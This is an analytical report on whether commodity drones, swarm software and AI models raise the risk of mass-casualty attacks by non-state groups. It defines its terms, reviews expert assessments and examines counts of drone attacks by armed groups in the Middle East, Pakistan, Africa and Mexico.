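# Commodity drones, swarm software and the risk of mass-casualty attacks

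## Commodity drones, swarms and the meaning of uplift

Consumer drones, the free software that flies them and the vision models that recognise objects in their camera images have become cheap and easy to get. Surveyors, film crews and rescue teams use them every day. For about a decade, security researchers have also asked whether these products make it easier for people without state backing to kill or injure large numbers, and whether limits in drone software or safeguards in AI models make a difference. Vague terms make the dispute harder to settle. Reporters and officials use "swarm" for several quite different things, and a claim that drones make attacks "easier" is unclear unless it specifies what they are being compared with.

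### Aircraft, autopilots and detection models

A commodity drone is a small uncrewed aircraft sold to the public or assembled from parts on general sale. Most carry a camera. American owners registered more than 670,000 drones with the Federal Aviation Administration across 2016 and 2017, a figure that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) cited to show how fast the market was growing. Many components are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

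Autopilot software keeps the aircraft stable and flies it along a route. A surveyor marks out a field on a map and the drone covers it in even strips, with nobody at the controls. Much of this code is open source, so anyone may copy and change it. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a July 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces nearly two decades of such commercial and hobbyist development. Coordination software, a further layer, divides a job among several aircraft and keeps them from colliding, which helps a rescue team search a whole hillside.

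A detection model marks objects such as people or vehicles in camera images and gives each a label and a position. How the output is used depends on the person or software that receives it. Conservationists, for example, use such models to count animals from the air. Militaries also use vision software for terminal guidance, which steers a drone through the last part of its flight after a person has chosen the target. A drone can have terminal guidance without being part of a swarm.

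### What counts as a swarm

A piloted drone has one person at the controls. A massed attack uses many drones at once, whether or not they coordinate with one another. A dozen pilots flying together would count, and so would a hundred drones on preloaded routes. In a swarm, several drones exchange information and adjust to one another in flight without a pilot for each. Each drone in a light show follows its own script without responding to the others, so the show is not a swarm, although it looks coordinated.

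A swarm can be distinguished from a scripted drone show by what happens when one aircraft fails. The other drones in a swarm rearrange themselves to cover the gap, while a scripted show is left with a dark spot in the picture.

Even specialists disagree about what counts as a swarm. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, says the media wrongly call the display at the 2018 Winter Olympics a swarm, because the drones flew a programmed pattern and did not interact. Zachary Kallenborn, a national security consultant, defines a swarm in much the same way, as platforms that alter their behaviour by communicating with one another, but gives the same display as an example. Verbruggen's view is better supported, because RUSI also describes light shows as entirely pre-programmed, and a scripted show does not meet Kallenborn's own definition.

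Reporters' confusion is understandable because, like defenders, they cannot see from the ground how the drones are controlled. *Defining the Swarm* (2022), from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-linked centre in Germany, explains why a shared definition has been hard to write. Developers care about how autonomous the drones are, while commanders care about what the group can do and how a human stays in charge of it. Defenders care most about the number of aircraft and how they move, and the centre advises them to treat any group that seems to operate together as a swarm unless proven otherwise.

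Usage also varies among people who know how the drones work. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* applies the phrase "rudimentary swarm" to mass launches of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, and attributes the power of such a swarm to its numbers. *Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, objects that a hundred drones on pre-set routes are only a large salvo. A count of "swarm attacks" in headlines is therefore a count of large launches, and doesn't show whether coordination software was involved. The label is also politically significant, because some analysts class armed swarms as weapons of mass destruction.

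Swarms in the strict sense remain rare and belong to states. Verbruggen wrote in 2021 that none had yet appeared on a battlefield. Militarnyi now describes Ukrainian systems that show some real swarm behaviour, in groups of up to about 25. RUSI describes most current practice as one operator controlling many drones through software.

### Mass casualties and uplift

A mass-casualty attack is one with more victims than local emergency and health services can handle. This definition follows the World Health Organization's *Mass Casualty Management in Emergency Units*, which describes a sudden surge of patients that overwhelms local medical resources. The threshold therefore depends on the place, because thirty badly injured people might overwhelm a rural clinic but not a large city's hospitals. Legislators have preferred a fixed number. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola,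 Ball and colleagues, 2026), two laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, concern risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. A fixed number is easier to apply across countries, but it doesn't account for how well a place can cope. Most drone attacks, including lethal ones, could fall below both thresholds, so evidence about drone attacks in general isn't enough to assess the risk of mass casualties.

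Uplift is what a tool lets a person do beyond what they could have done with other available means, so it depends on what those means are. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point compares AI models with ordinary public sources, and presents a benchmark that grades answers against web searches. By this measure, a model that repeats a public manual provides little uplift, and one that invents a plausible falsehood provides none. For a drone, the comparison has to include older means of violence. A drone adds no victims if the attacker would otherwise have done equal harm in another way.

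Researchers on cyberattacks have put the idea into a formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as a ratio:

efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without it

An uplift ratio doesn't show the starting probability. Raising the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is a tenfold uplift. Raising it from 40% to 60% is only a 1.5-fold uplift, but it adds over two hundred times as many successes per attempt, so it helps to ask for both the ratio and the absolute increase.

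The starting point depends mostly on who is using the tool. In *Swarming Terror*, Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022) point out that buying many drones is fairly easy but finding people to fly them is not. They expect that a large, well-resourced group might train many pilots but would still struggle to coordinate them, and they consider such coordination all but impossible for a lone person. Software that replaces pilots could therefore matter most to people acting alone.

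An armed group, meaning a non-state organisation that uses violence, already has members, money and perhaps a workshop. A state sponsor may also give a group finished aircraft and training. Commodity products then add less to what the group has, and its successes are poor evidence of what an unsupported group could do. Supported and unsupported groups can be hard to tell apart. For example, Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, but Kallenborn and colleagues note that later evidence pointed to Iran.

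In its modelling of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports no strong correlation between an attacker's capability and efficacy uplift, so the least capable attackers do not always gain the most there. Even a large gain can leave a beginner far from success.

### The binding constraint

Suppose an undertaking has three steps, A, B and C, and fails unless a person completes all of them. The numbers here are invented. The person has a 90% chance of completing A, an 80% chance of completing B after A, and a 2% chance of completing C after both. The chance of completing the whole is the product:

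0.9 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0144, or about 1.4%

| Change | A | B | C | Whole | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 2% | 1.44% | 1 |
| A becomes certain | 100% | 80% | 2% | 1.6% | 1.11 times |
| A and B become certain | 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% | 1.39 times |
| C rises to 20% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 14.4% | 10 times |

Perfect tools for both easy steps raise the overall probability of success from 1.4% to 2%. A tool that makes C easier, though still hard, raises it tenfold. Step C is the binding constraint, meaning the step that stops the undertaking, so that easing the others changes little. Improving a step with probability *p* can multiply the overall probability by at most 1/*p*, which is 1.11 for A and 50 for C.

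Showing that drones, autopilots and detection models are each easy to get is therefore not enough. If they belong to A and B, their falling price has already had most of the effect it can have on the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The dispute is largely about whether they do, or whether one of them makes C easier.

The arithmetic has two important exceptions. Anterola and colleagues distinguish chains in which every step is necessary from steps that a person can complete by any one of several routes. If there were two independent routes through C, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or just under 4%. A control that closed one route would leave the other open, so a restriction on a single product can fail even when it works as designed.

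The other exception is when a tool increases the number of people who try. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts separately from the chance of success, because a tool can raise one without the other. In the invented example, about 14 of every 1,000 people who start will finish. If making step A certain to succeed also tripled the number who start, 48 would finish, almost entirely because more people tried. This assumes the newcomers are as able as the rest at step C, which is doubtful.

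A trial on cyberattacks found something like this pattern in real people. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set 157 participants the same multi-step challenges and gave half of them access to AI models. Novices gained most on the first questions. On the easiest full chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained participants, but the estimates for finishing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The trial used models from 2025, including GPT-5. Today's models are much stronger, so the sizes of these effects may have changed. The method of measuring early steps and completion separately carries over to drones.

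Replacing the invented numbers with guesses would not make their product reliable. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that expert estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two.

### The concern as researchers stated it in 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, is the best-known early statement of the worry. It is now a historical document because it covers only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, a period that ended in 2023.

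Brundage and colleagues started from drone attacks that the Islamic State and Hamas had already carried out with human pilots and no AI. They expected autonomy to magnify this threat by letting one person, or a small group, do damage that had once needed many people. They observed that open-source code for face detection, navigation and multi-robot swarming "can easily be found". In the terms of the example above, this was evidence that some steps were easy, but it did not show which step was binding.

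They also considered where someone could intervene, starting with manufacturers. The Chinese firm DJI held about 70% of the world's consumer drone market, which made hardware easier to govern than AI software, though they warned that the market might later become less concentrated. Shops and other distributors were more numerous, but could still restrict sales. They saw fewer ways to control software because so much was already public, although large companies still kept the most powerful trained models on their own servers.

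For people who fly drones, the authors listed registration, pilot training and geofencing, which is software in the drone that stops or warns a pilot near restricted places. Regulators have since added Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position during flight. The authors also listed physical defences and international agreements, though they thought agreements were unlikely to stop a determined armed group. They judged controls on dangerous materials, the other measure on their list, to be reasonably effective in developed countries. That judgement is somewhat at odds with the alarm elsewhere in their argument, because it suggests that the hardest step in an attack may have little to do with drones or software.

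### What each kind of evidence could establish

Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a successful attempt causes. Counts of past attacks provide evidence about the first and last of these, since they can show whether armed groups use drones more often and whether the attacks kill more people. But they don't show what the same groups would have done without drones, and they leave out plans abandoned early.

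A reconstruction of a single attack can prove that a certain kind of actor, with a certain amount of help, completed every step once, but it can't show how many others tried and failed. Public demonstrations of swarm software show what skilled engineers can do in conditions they choose, and a beginner may achieve far less. Changes to geofencing allow a rarer kind of test, because manufacturers altered one restriction at a known time. Comparing incidents before and after could isolate the effect of that change, provided that nothing else important changed in the same months.

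Tests of AI models differ in what they show about uplift. Murray and colleagues favour benchmarks because they are cheap and comparable across models, but treat them as indirect evidence of risk. Trials with human participants measure uplift itself, but they are expensive and their results describe models that developers soon replace. Refusal tests check whether a model declines harmful requests, as it was trained to do, so they measure only its willingness to answer. They are also less informative about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot recall.

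Former fighters and court records give the most direct evidence of the binding constraint, because a person who gave up, or whom the police stopped, can sometimes say at which step. This sample is biased towards people who were caught or were willing to be interviewed. For attacks that have never happened, expert judgement may be the only evidence. Because the estimates differ so widely, Downes and Hobbs would use experts' models to find where they disagree, then research those points.

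## Expert assessments of the threat

No armed group is known to have used a true swarm. Experts therefore base their assessments on what states can do with the technology and on how armed groups have chosen weapons in the past. They mostly agree that the hardware is cheap, but disagree about who would want such a weapon and whether anyone able to make one work would choose it over simpler means.

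### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny autonomous drones that hunt people. It had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. Its creator, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that autonomy is enough to make weapons capable of mass destruction, because their owner can send out any number of them without needing a person to operate each one.

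In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, Kallenborn (2020) found existing definitions of the term little help. One count had found 20 within the US government alone. Some definitions list the weapons that qualify, usually nuclear, biological and chemical ones, so they can't settle the status of a new weapon. Others go by effect, which would include the hijacked airliners of September 2001. Kallenborn instead identified three reasons why governments treat these weapons as a separate class: the amount of harm they do, the moral objection to weapons that cannot spare civilians, and the unusual way they injure, through disease, poison or radiation.

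Kallenborn classes drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction only if they are armed and fully autonomous. A swarm could in principle cause enough harm to qualify, because its owner can keep adding drones as long as the software can coordinate them. It doesn't qualify by the manner of injury, since it would carry ordinary weapons. The moral objection depends on who chooses the targets. If a person does, Kallenborn sees no difference from any other long-range weapon. A swarm that moves and selects targets by itself, however, cannot reliably tell a soldier from a farmer who owns a rifle.

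The classification relies heavily on the premise that machines cannot discriminate in this way. Kallenborn cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thought in 2012 that machines might manage limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. Another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, argues that machines could eventually do better than soldiers, who get frightened and see what they expect to see. Vision models have improved a great deal since 2020, but a machine that recognises a rifle would still have to judge whether the person holding it is a combatant, or is wounded and out of the fight. Arkin's argument also applies only to weapons whose makers want them to discriminate.

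Kallenborn also concluded that swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent, meaning a threat that stops a rival state from acting. A deterrent has to be reliable and credible to the rival. When Kallenborn wrote, 537 counter-drone products were already on the market, while almost nothing protects a population from a nuclear strike. This conclusion is compatible with the finding that a swarm could kill many unprotected people, because a terrorist attack has to work only once, rather than whenever it is needed against a prepared state.

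The label "weapon of mass destruction" matters mainly for law. Treaties ban such weapons from the seabed and outer space without defining them. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, and Kallenborn suggests extending it to ready-made autonomous swarms and the software behind them. States would first need to set a threshold, because an autonomous swarm with a single armed drone would technically qualify. Kallenborn proposes a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the weapons they carry.

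A classification describes the finished weapon and doesn't address who could build it. In 2020 Kallenborn was fairly reassuring about access, judging that only states with advanced militaries were likely to field sophisticated swarms in the near term, though armed groups might manage basic ones later.

### Who would want one, and who could fly it

*A Plague of Locusts?* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) treats the threat of terrorism with several drones at once as a function of motivation and capability. The attractions for an attacker include the possibility of mass casualties, less personal risk and publicity, but the obstacles are the skills required, a steep learning curve and a real chance of failure.

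Kallenborn and colleagues think the most likely users of drone swarms are jihadist and other Middle Eastern militants who have already flown single drones. They name the Islamic State, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all of which except the Islamic State have had Iranian help. They write that a group could develop the capability itself, receive it from a state, steal it, or take it through a cyberattack. Cheap consumer products and free software matter mostly to groups that develop their own. The forecast may well be right about which groups to watch but still be of little use in judging how much commodity drones and software would help people without state support.

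*Swarming Terror*, by Kallenborn and colleagues, describes a shortage of pilots. The shortage matters because most terrorist cells have only a handful of members and one person can fly only a few drones at a time. The paper cites research by Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who estimated that a pilot's performance collapses beyond about four aircraft at once.

That estimate dates from 2008 and describes people using the control systems of the time. Militaries now commonly use software that lets one operator direct many drones, as the RUSI commentary described. The finding that control is hard therefore holds only while such software is difficult to get or use. Kallenborn held the same position in 2025. *From Autonomy to Swarms*, which he wrote for HSToday with the retired police officer John Sullivan after Ukraine's mass drone raid on Russian airbases, predicts that armed groups will launch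 drones in larger numbers, but adds that true swarming "will necessarily increase the cost and difficulty" of an attack. Kallenborn and Sullivan describe criminal and terrorist drone use as still experimental, and they want analysts to compare drones with the alternatives because "novel does not mean better".

Motive is a further difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses it in connection with biological weapons. Even groups that kill many civilians usually have a political aim and supporters to keep, so indiscriminate slaughter can work against them. Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about cults and what the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists, who want social collapse and have no constituency to lose. If this carries over to drones, the people most willing to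 cause mass casualties would often be isolated individuals, for whom Kallenborn and colleagues think coordination is hardest. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is an exception, because it wanted mass death and had scientists and engineers among its members, but it had only limited success with its weapons.

### Long plateaus and sudden bursts

Some terrorism researchers think that assessments based only on present capability are misleading, because capability does not grow smoothly. They borrow the idea of punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology, in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. On their account, armed groups experimented with drones from the 1990s until about 2014 but achieved little. The Islamic State then turned consumer drones into weapons on a large scale within a few years. Other groups copied its methods, and from 2018 the pace of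 change slowed again. These researchers expect the war in Ukraine to start another period of rapid change, because it has produced enormous numbers of cheap drones and open discussion of what works.

The forecast depends on armed groups learning from other people's wars, and there is good evidence that they do. It also depends on a group in hiding being able to apply what a state at war has learned, which is much less certain. The Islamic State was an unusual group when it made its breakthrough, because it held cities with factories and universities, recruited technical specialists and bought parts through companies in several countries. The US Treasury later linked a single front company to more than $500,000 of drone-related transactions in half a year. The researchers themselves doubt that a group without territory, dependable suppliers or a state sponsor could keep up a large drone campaign.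 They think a single large attack or a short series is more plausible, coordinated by people rather than autonomous software.

Punctuated equilibrium is a weak guide to when the threat will change. The record contains only one completed burst, and ten more quiet years would fit the pattern as well as a sudden change next spring. The Houthis' long-range drones also appeared in the middle of the supposed plateau, largely because of Iran.

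*The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a paper by Broekaert and Clarke for the Hudson Institute, describes how terrorist groups adopt new technology. Their first experiments go badly, but they improve with practice and as commercial products get better. They then break through and enter a contest with the authorities trying to stop them. A clumsy first attempt is therefore weak evidence that a technology is beyond a group's reach. Broekaert and Clarke expect some drone techniques from Ukraine to spread to Islamic State branches, but not the costly, integrated systems that Ukraine fields. They also think terrorists may decide simple drones serve them better.

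### The argument that only integration remains

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives the most alarming assessment. Writing in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Choussat argues that the technology for small, fully autonomous weapons mostly exists already and only has to be combined in one small machine.

Choussat argues that armies in Ukraine still rely on human pilots, despite advances in autonomy, because they have to avoid killing their own troops. Telling friend from enemy on a battlefield full of deception still takes a person. An attacker who didn't care whom they harmed would not need that ability. The absence of fully autonomous weapons from the front line is therefore poor evidence that indiscriminate ones are far away.

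Choussat argues that states will keep improving autonomy for their own military reasons, and that the results will spread because the parts are ordinary consumer goods and drones have too many legitimate uses for governments to suppress them. Kallenborn reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. The 2020 study classifies autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. Kallenborn saw this inability as a moral and legal defect, while Choussat treats telling them apart as a requirement that the worst users could drop.

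The argument about human pilots is sound and removes one common reason for reassurance, but it does not show that everything else is easy. Discrimination could be the hardest problem that armies face without being the only hard one. Choussat's "integration" includes better navigation as well as fitting all the equipment into a small, efficient aircraft, and at least part of that engineering is still to be done. In terms of the earlier three-step example, Choussat has shown that A and B are easy, but calling C "integration" makes it sound easier than it may be.

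The thesis is also weaker for people without state backing than for states. Choussat expects such weapons to be most useful to hostile states, and writes more tentatively that terrorist groups "might be able to build, or at least acquire" large numbers of them through smuggling or state sponsorship. A group that receives finished weapons from a government does not benefit from cheap consumer parts.

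### The case for scepticism

CSIS argues that terrorist organisations prefer methods that already work, because they operate under pressure with little money and can lose members, supporters or their hiding place if an innovation fails. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to its brief. CSIS expects AI to make a cumulative rather than revolutionary difference, with modest gains in competence among less skilled attackers.

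A group working in secret risks discovery each time it tests a new device, and the price of parts doesn't reflect that risk. If each trial had a 5% chance of attracting police attention, an invented figure, the chance of getting through twenty trials unnoticed would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. An unfamiliar system needs more trials than a familiar one, which gives a rational group a reason to stay with old methods even if the new one would be better once it worked.

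CSIS's conclusion concerns AI in general and doesn't settle the matter for drones. The brief calls the combination of AI and drones an immediate risk. The 80% figure describes which weapons attackers use most often, but mass-casualty attacks are rare, and an uncommon method could still account for the worst attack of a decade.

In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) use affordance theory to reach a similar conclusion. The psychologist James Gibson used "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A tree, for example, can offer food, a refuge or a lookout, depending on the animal. Applied to tools, the theory separates a product's features from what a particular user can do with them. A false affordance is something a user wrongly believes a tool lets them do. A swarm could offer an untrained person a false affordance,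 although the paper doesn't discuss this case.

Glazzard and colleagues combine two existing checklists to judge what attracts terrorists to a technology, and sort the 19 items under capability, availability and effect. They then look for evidence that generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) has changed what terrorists can do in propaganda, recruitment, reconnaissance and attack methods. They find gains in efficiency, especially for propaganda and research, but little sign of transformation, and most of the frightening uses remain hypothetical.

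Glazzard and colleagues support this with two earlier alarms. After 2001, political leaders warned that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, and later that they would launch devastating cyberattacks. Attackers meanwhile turned to knives and vehicles, and Glazzard and colleagues know of no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. They also think that false alarms do harm. False alarms take up money and attention, and they can start what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it.

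This evidence applies to drones only by analogy, and the analogy is imperfect. A language model mostly reorganises information that a determined person could already have found, whereas a drone gives an armed group access to the air, which few such groups had before. "Efficiency rather than transformation" may therefore describe chatbots better than drones. Glazzard and colleagues also acknowledge that no one has tested the two checklists empirically.

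### Cheap and simple tools

The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin expects violent groups to adopt technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, multi-use, mature, commercially available and customisable. Consumer drones fit that description closely. The sceptics' premise that terrorists favour whatever is cheap and easy is therefore a reason to expect them to favour drones, as several groups have.

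Experts have underestimated the threat from terrorist drones before. Broekaert and Clarke quote the terrorism scholar Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits he "brushed aside early concerns" about the spread of drones. Like many colleagues, he expected terrorists to use large military drones, as the United States did, and American air power to deal with them. The Islamic State adapted small drones instead. These experts should have asked what terrorists could do with an ordinary product rather than whether they could copy an advanced weapon.

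But the reply explains only why armed groups took up single drones, and perhaps why they will fly more of them at once. A true swarm fits Cronin's list much less well today because it is neither simple nor mature. That could change if manufacturers made cooperation between aircraft a standard feature, so the sceptics' argument is stronger as a description of the present than as a forecast. CSIS accepts the mechanism, noting that terrorists usually adopt technologies that are already on sale, in wide use or proven by others.

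Attackers' adoption of drones also needn't lead to mass casualties. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, finds that lone attackers and small cells increasingly try to use commercial drones, but notes that these drones can carry little and puts more weight on the fear they cause. An attacker who wants publicity may get it from a drone that injures few people or none. Growing use would then be evidence that attackers find drones attractive, but almost no evidence of how much harm the worst attacks could do.

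### Do cheap parts make a cheap whole?

Much of the disagreement is about whether cheap components make a working system cheap. A example with invented numbers shows why they may not. A mountain rescue team wants twenty drones that search a hillside together. The drones cost $1,000 each, or $20,000 in total, and an engineer needs a year, at $100,000, to make them cooperate reliably. The hardware is a sixth of the $120,000 total, so halving the price of the drones would reduce the total by only about 8%, to $110,000.

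If the engineer publishes the finished software, a second rescue team working in similar terrain can copy it and pay only for the aircraft, which cost close to $20,000. Even with cheap parts, the first system is expensive because of the integration work, but copies can be cheap if somebody else has done that work and given it away.

The alarmed and sceptical assessments can therefore both be right, because they apply to different people. The CSIS argument holds for anyone who has to do the integration alone, since the work is long, likely to fail and risky to test. The argument is much weaker for someone who can download a complete and reliable system. Choussat's forecast depends on many people being able to do that, but Choussat also gives a reason to doubt that this will happen soon. Most states have little motive to build indiscriminate weapons, because the ability to distinguish between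 targets is useful on a battlefield.

Copying also has limits. Broekaert and Clarke draw on the terrorism researcher Brian Jackson's distinction between explicit knowledge, which can be written in a manual, and tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Late in the battle for Mosul in 2017, the quality of the Islamic State's vehicle bombs declined, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers were dead. Despite its years of experience, the group still depended on particular people. It is uncertain how far good software can replace such people. With consumer drones it already has to some extent, since a beginner can now fly an aircraft that once required a practised hobbyist.

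### How much weight expert judgement can bear

Agreement among these experts is weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests, because Kallenborn wrote or co-wrote four of the works discussed above and most of the authors draw on the same few precedents, chiefly the Islamic State and Ukraine. Broekaert and Clarke point out that many foiled plots never become public, so outside analysts don't know what fraction of terrorists' attempts they are seeing.

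In the past, experts underestimated the threat from small drones and overestimated the threat from terrorist cyberattacks, so a reader can't correct for their errors by adjusting every warning in the same direction.

Some forecasts are hard to test. Choussat thinks that cheap swarms will eventually be available to everyone, and that whether this takes 5, 10 or 15 years matters much less than being ready. That is reasonable advice about preparation, but nobody could refute the prediction before the 2040s. *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use*, which presents swarms as the biggest concern, ranks dangers by how bad they could be, without estimating how likely they are. Broekaert and Clarke are more careful, though they don't give a probability either. They call a large swarm attack a "Gray Swan", an event that is unlikely and severe but foreseeable, and they distinguish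 what is possible from what is plausible given how the Islamic State has behaved so far.

In *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, Ruberry (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that analysts think the jihadist movement is too fractured to repeat an operation as sophisticated as the September 11 attacks, but see equally dangerous threats from advanced technology. Both views can be correct only if technology can replace much of the organisation that those attacks required. In 2022, Kallenborn and colleagues doubted that it could do so for a lone person with many drones. Whether it can now depends on what the available software does when people other than its developers try to use it, and direct observation would be better evidence of that than expert opinion.

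## Counts of drone attacks by armed groups

Armed groups have now used drones often enough that researchers can count the attacks and begin to check the experts' conflicting views against events. The counts cover organisations such as insurgencies, militias and cartels, and contain little about people acting alone.

### Haugstvedt's list, 2006 to 2023

*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) lists 1,122 attacks with armed drones by non-state groups between 2006 and the end of 2023. Haugstvedt, a researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, searched open sources: automatic news alerts, weekly searches for articles and research, an online conflict map, the Global Terrorism Database and an analyst's collection of Islamic State attacks. The list also draws on social media posts.

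The list begins in 2006, when Hezbollah sent three drones towards Israel and Israeli jets shot them all down. The next recorded attack came eight years later. The yearly total peaked in 2017, almost entirely because the Islamic State was defending Mosul and Raqqa. No year exceeded that peak until 2023, when Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and several Iranian-linked militias were all fighting. Consumer drones were on sale throughout, so the total seems to depend at least as much on which wars are under way as on which drones people can buy.

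The Middle East and North Africa account for 91.3% of the attacks. The Houthis carried out 431 and the Islamic State 257, together 61% of the total. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9%. Iran may have supplied some of their drones, so their attacks are weak evidence of what people can do with consumer products alone.

Haugstvedt recorded a single drone in 79% of attacks. That figure partly reflects the coding rules, which were to enter one drone unless a report specified otherwise, and two when a report used the plural without a number. Haugstvedt recorded two drones in 161 attacks and three in 26, which leaves about 49 attacks, or 4%, with four or more. The two largest attacks, both launched by the Houthis, involved 17 and 14 drones, and defenders reportedly destroyed every drone.

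About half of the attacks were against military targets. Haugstvedt concludes that, with a few exceptions, the attacks did not cause mass casualties and the groups were not actively seeking them. If that is right about their motives, the low death tolls reflect how these groups chose to fight rather than a limit on what drones could do.

### Deaths per attack

Haugstvedt found death tolls for 623 of the attacks, with 494 deaths in total:

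494 ÷ 623 = 0.79 deaths per attack

Two attacks account for 200 of those deaths. One, by the Houthis, killed 111 soldiers at a military compound in Marib, Yemen, in January 2020. The other killed at least 89 people at a military college in Homs, Syria, in October 2023. The attackers used missiles as well as drones both times, so the share of deaths that the drones caused is unknown. Leaving the two attacks out gives:

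(494 − 111 − 89) ÷ (623 − 2) = 294 ÷ 621 = 0.47 deaths per attack

Even 0.47 may be too high for drones alone, because rockets or missiles accompanied them in many of the other attacks as well.

The remaining 499 attacks have no known toll. If none of them killed anyone, the average over all 1,122 would be 0.44 deaths per attack, or 0.26 without the two deadliest. Some of the 499 probably killed people in places reporters could not reach. But defenders intercepted 37.3% of all the attacks, so many of the 499 probably killed no one.

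An average is in any case a poor guide to mass-casualty attacks, because a few events do so much of the harm. Two attacks out of 623 produced 40% of the deaths. The other 294 deaths leave room for at most five more attacks that killed over 50 people, since six would need at least 306. (Fifty is the figure in the California and New York AI laws, which also count serious injuries.)

### Newer counts from Pakistan, Africa and Mexico

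Haugstvedt's list ends just as drone use was spreading. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by the monitoring organisation Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), reports that 469 armed groups had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Armed groups flew drones in at least 17 countries that year. Because the review counts groups rather than attacks, a militia that attacked once adds as much to the total as one that attacks every day, and a war among dozens of small militias adds more than a war with one large insurgency.

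*From Defence to Offence* (Baloch, 2026) reports at least 405 quadcopter attacks in Pakistan in 2025, all in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. The number comes from the army's spokesman, according to South Asian Voices (2026). The Khorasan Diary, a news portal that tracks militants in the region, counted far fewer, with about 83 attacks up to October 2025 and six in the same period of 2024, according to the Singapore research school RSIS. At the 2025 pace, the portal's total for the full year would have been only 100 to 110.

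The portal's own series rose almost fourteenfold, but some of the increase reflects greater publicity. RSIS notes that militants were already attacking with drones in 2024 but kept quiet because they feared a public backlash. In 2025 they began to claim the attacks.

Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026) used unpublished ACLED data to count drone attacks in West Africa for a Reuters investigation, *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, carried out 187 attacks between 2023 and mid-November 2026. Adding attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in Mali, and its predecessors brings the total to 235. JNIM's first attempt, in September 2023, hurt nobody. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) had documented 245 strikes by July across a wider area, the Sahel and the Lake Chad Basin. One of those strikes used 25 drones.

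The pace of the increase is less clear. ADF, a US military magazine on African security, reports nearly 60 attacks across the continent in 2025, almost triple the number in 2024. If that figure is right, most of ACLED's 235 would have to fall in 2026. Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* gives an earlier ACLED figure of at least 69 JNIM strikes in Mali and Burkina Faso since 2023. The jump from 69 to 187 could reflect a surge this year, a wider definition or both.

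An FLA spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained the group's members for 30 days in 2023, though Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that the country supports illegal armed groups in the region. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not establish whether JNIM, the FLA's ally and the heaviest drone user, benefited from the training.

A study by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, used ACLED data to count drone attacks in Mexico by cartels and other criminal groups. It found 221 between 2021 and 2025, only 27 of which killed anyone. Those 27 attacks killed 77 people, an average of 0.35 deaths across all 221. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) summarises the study.

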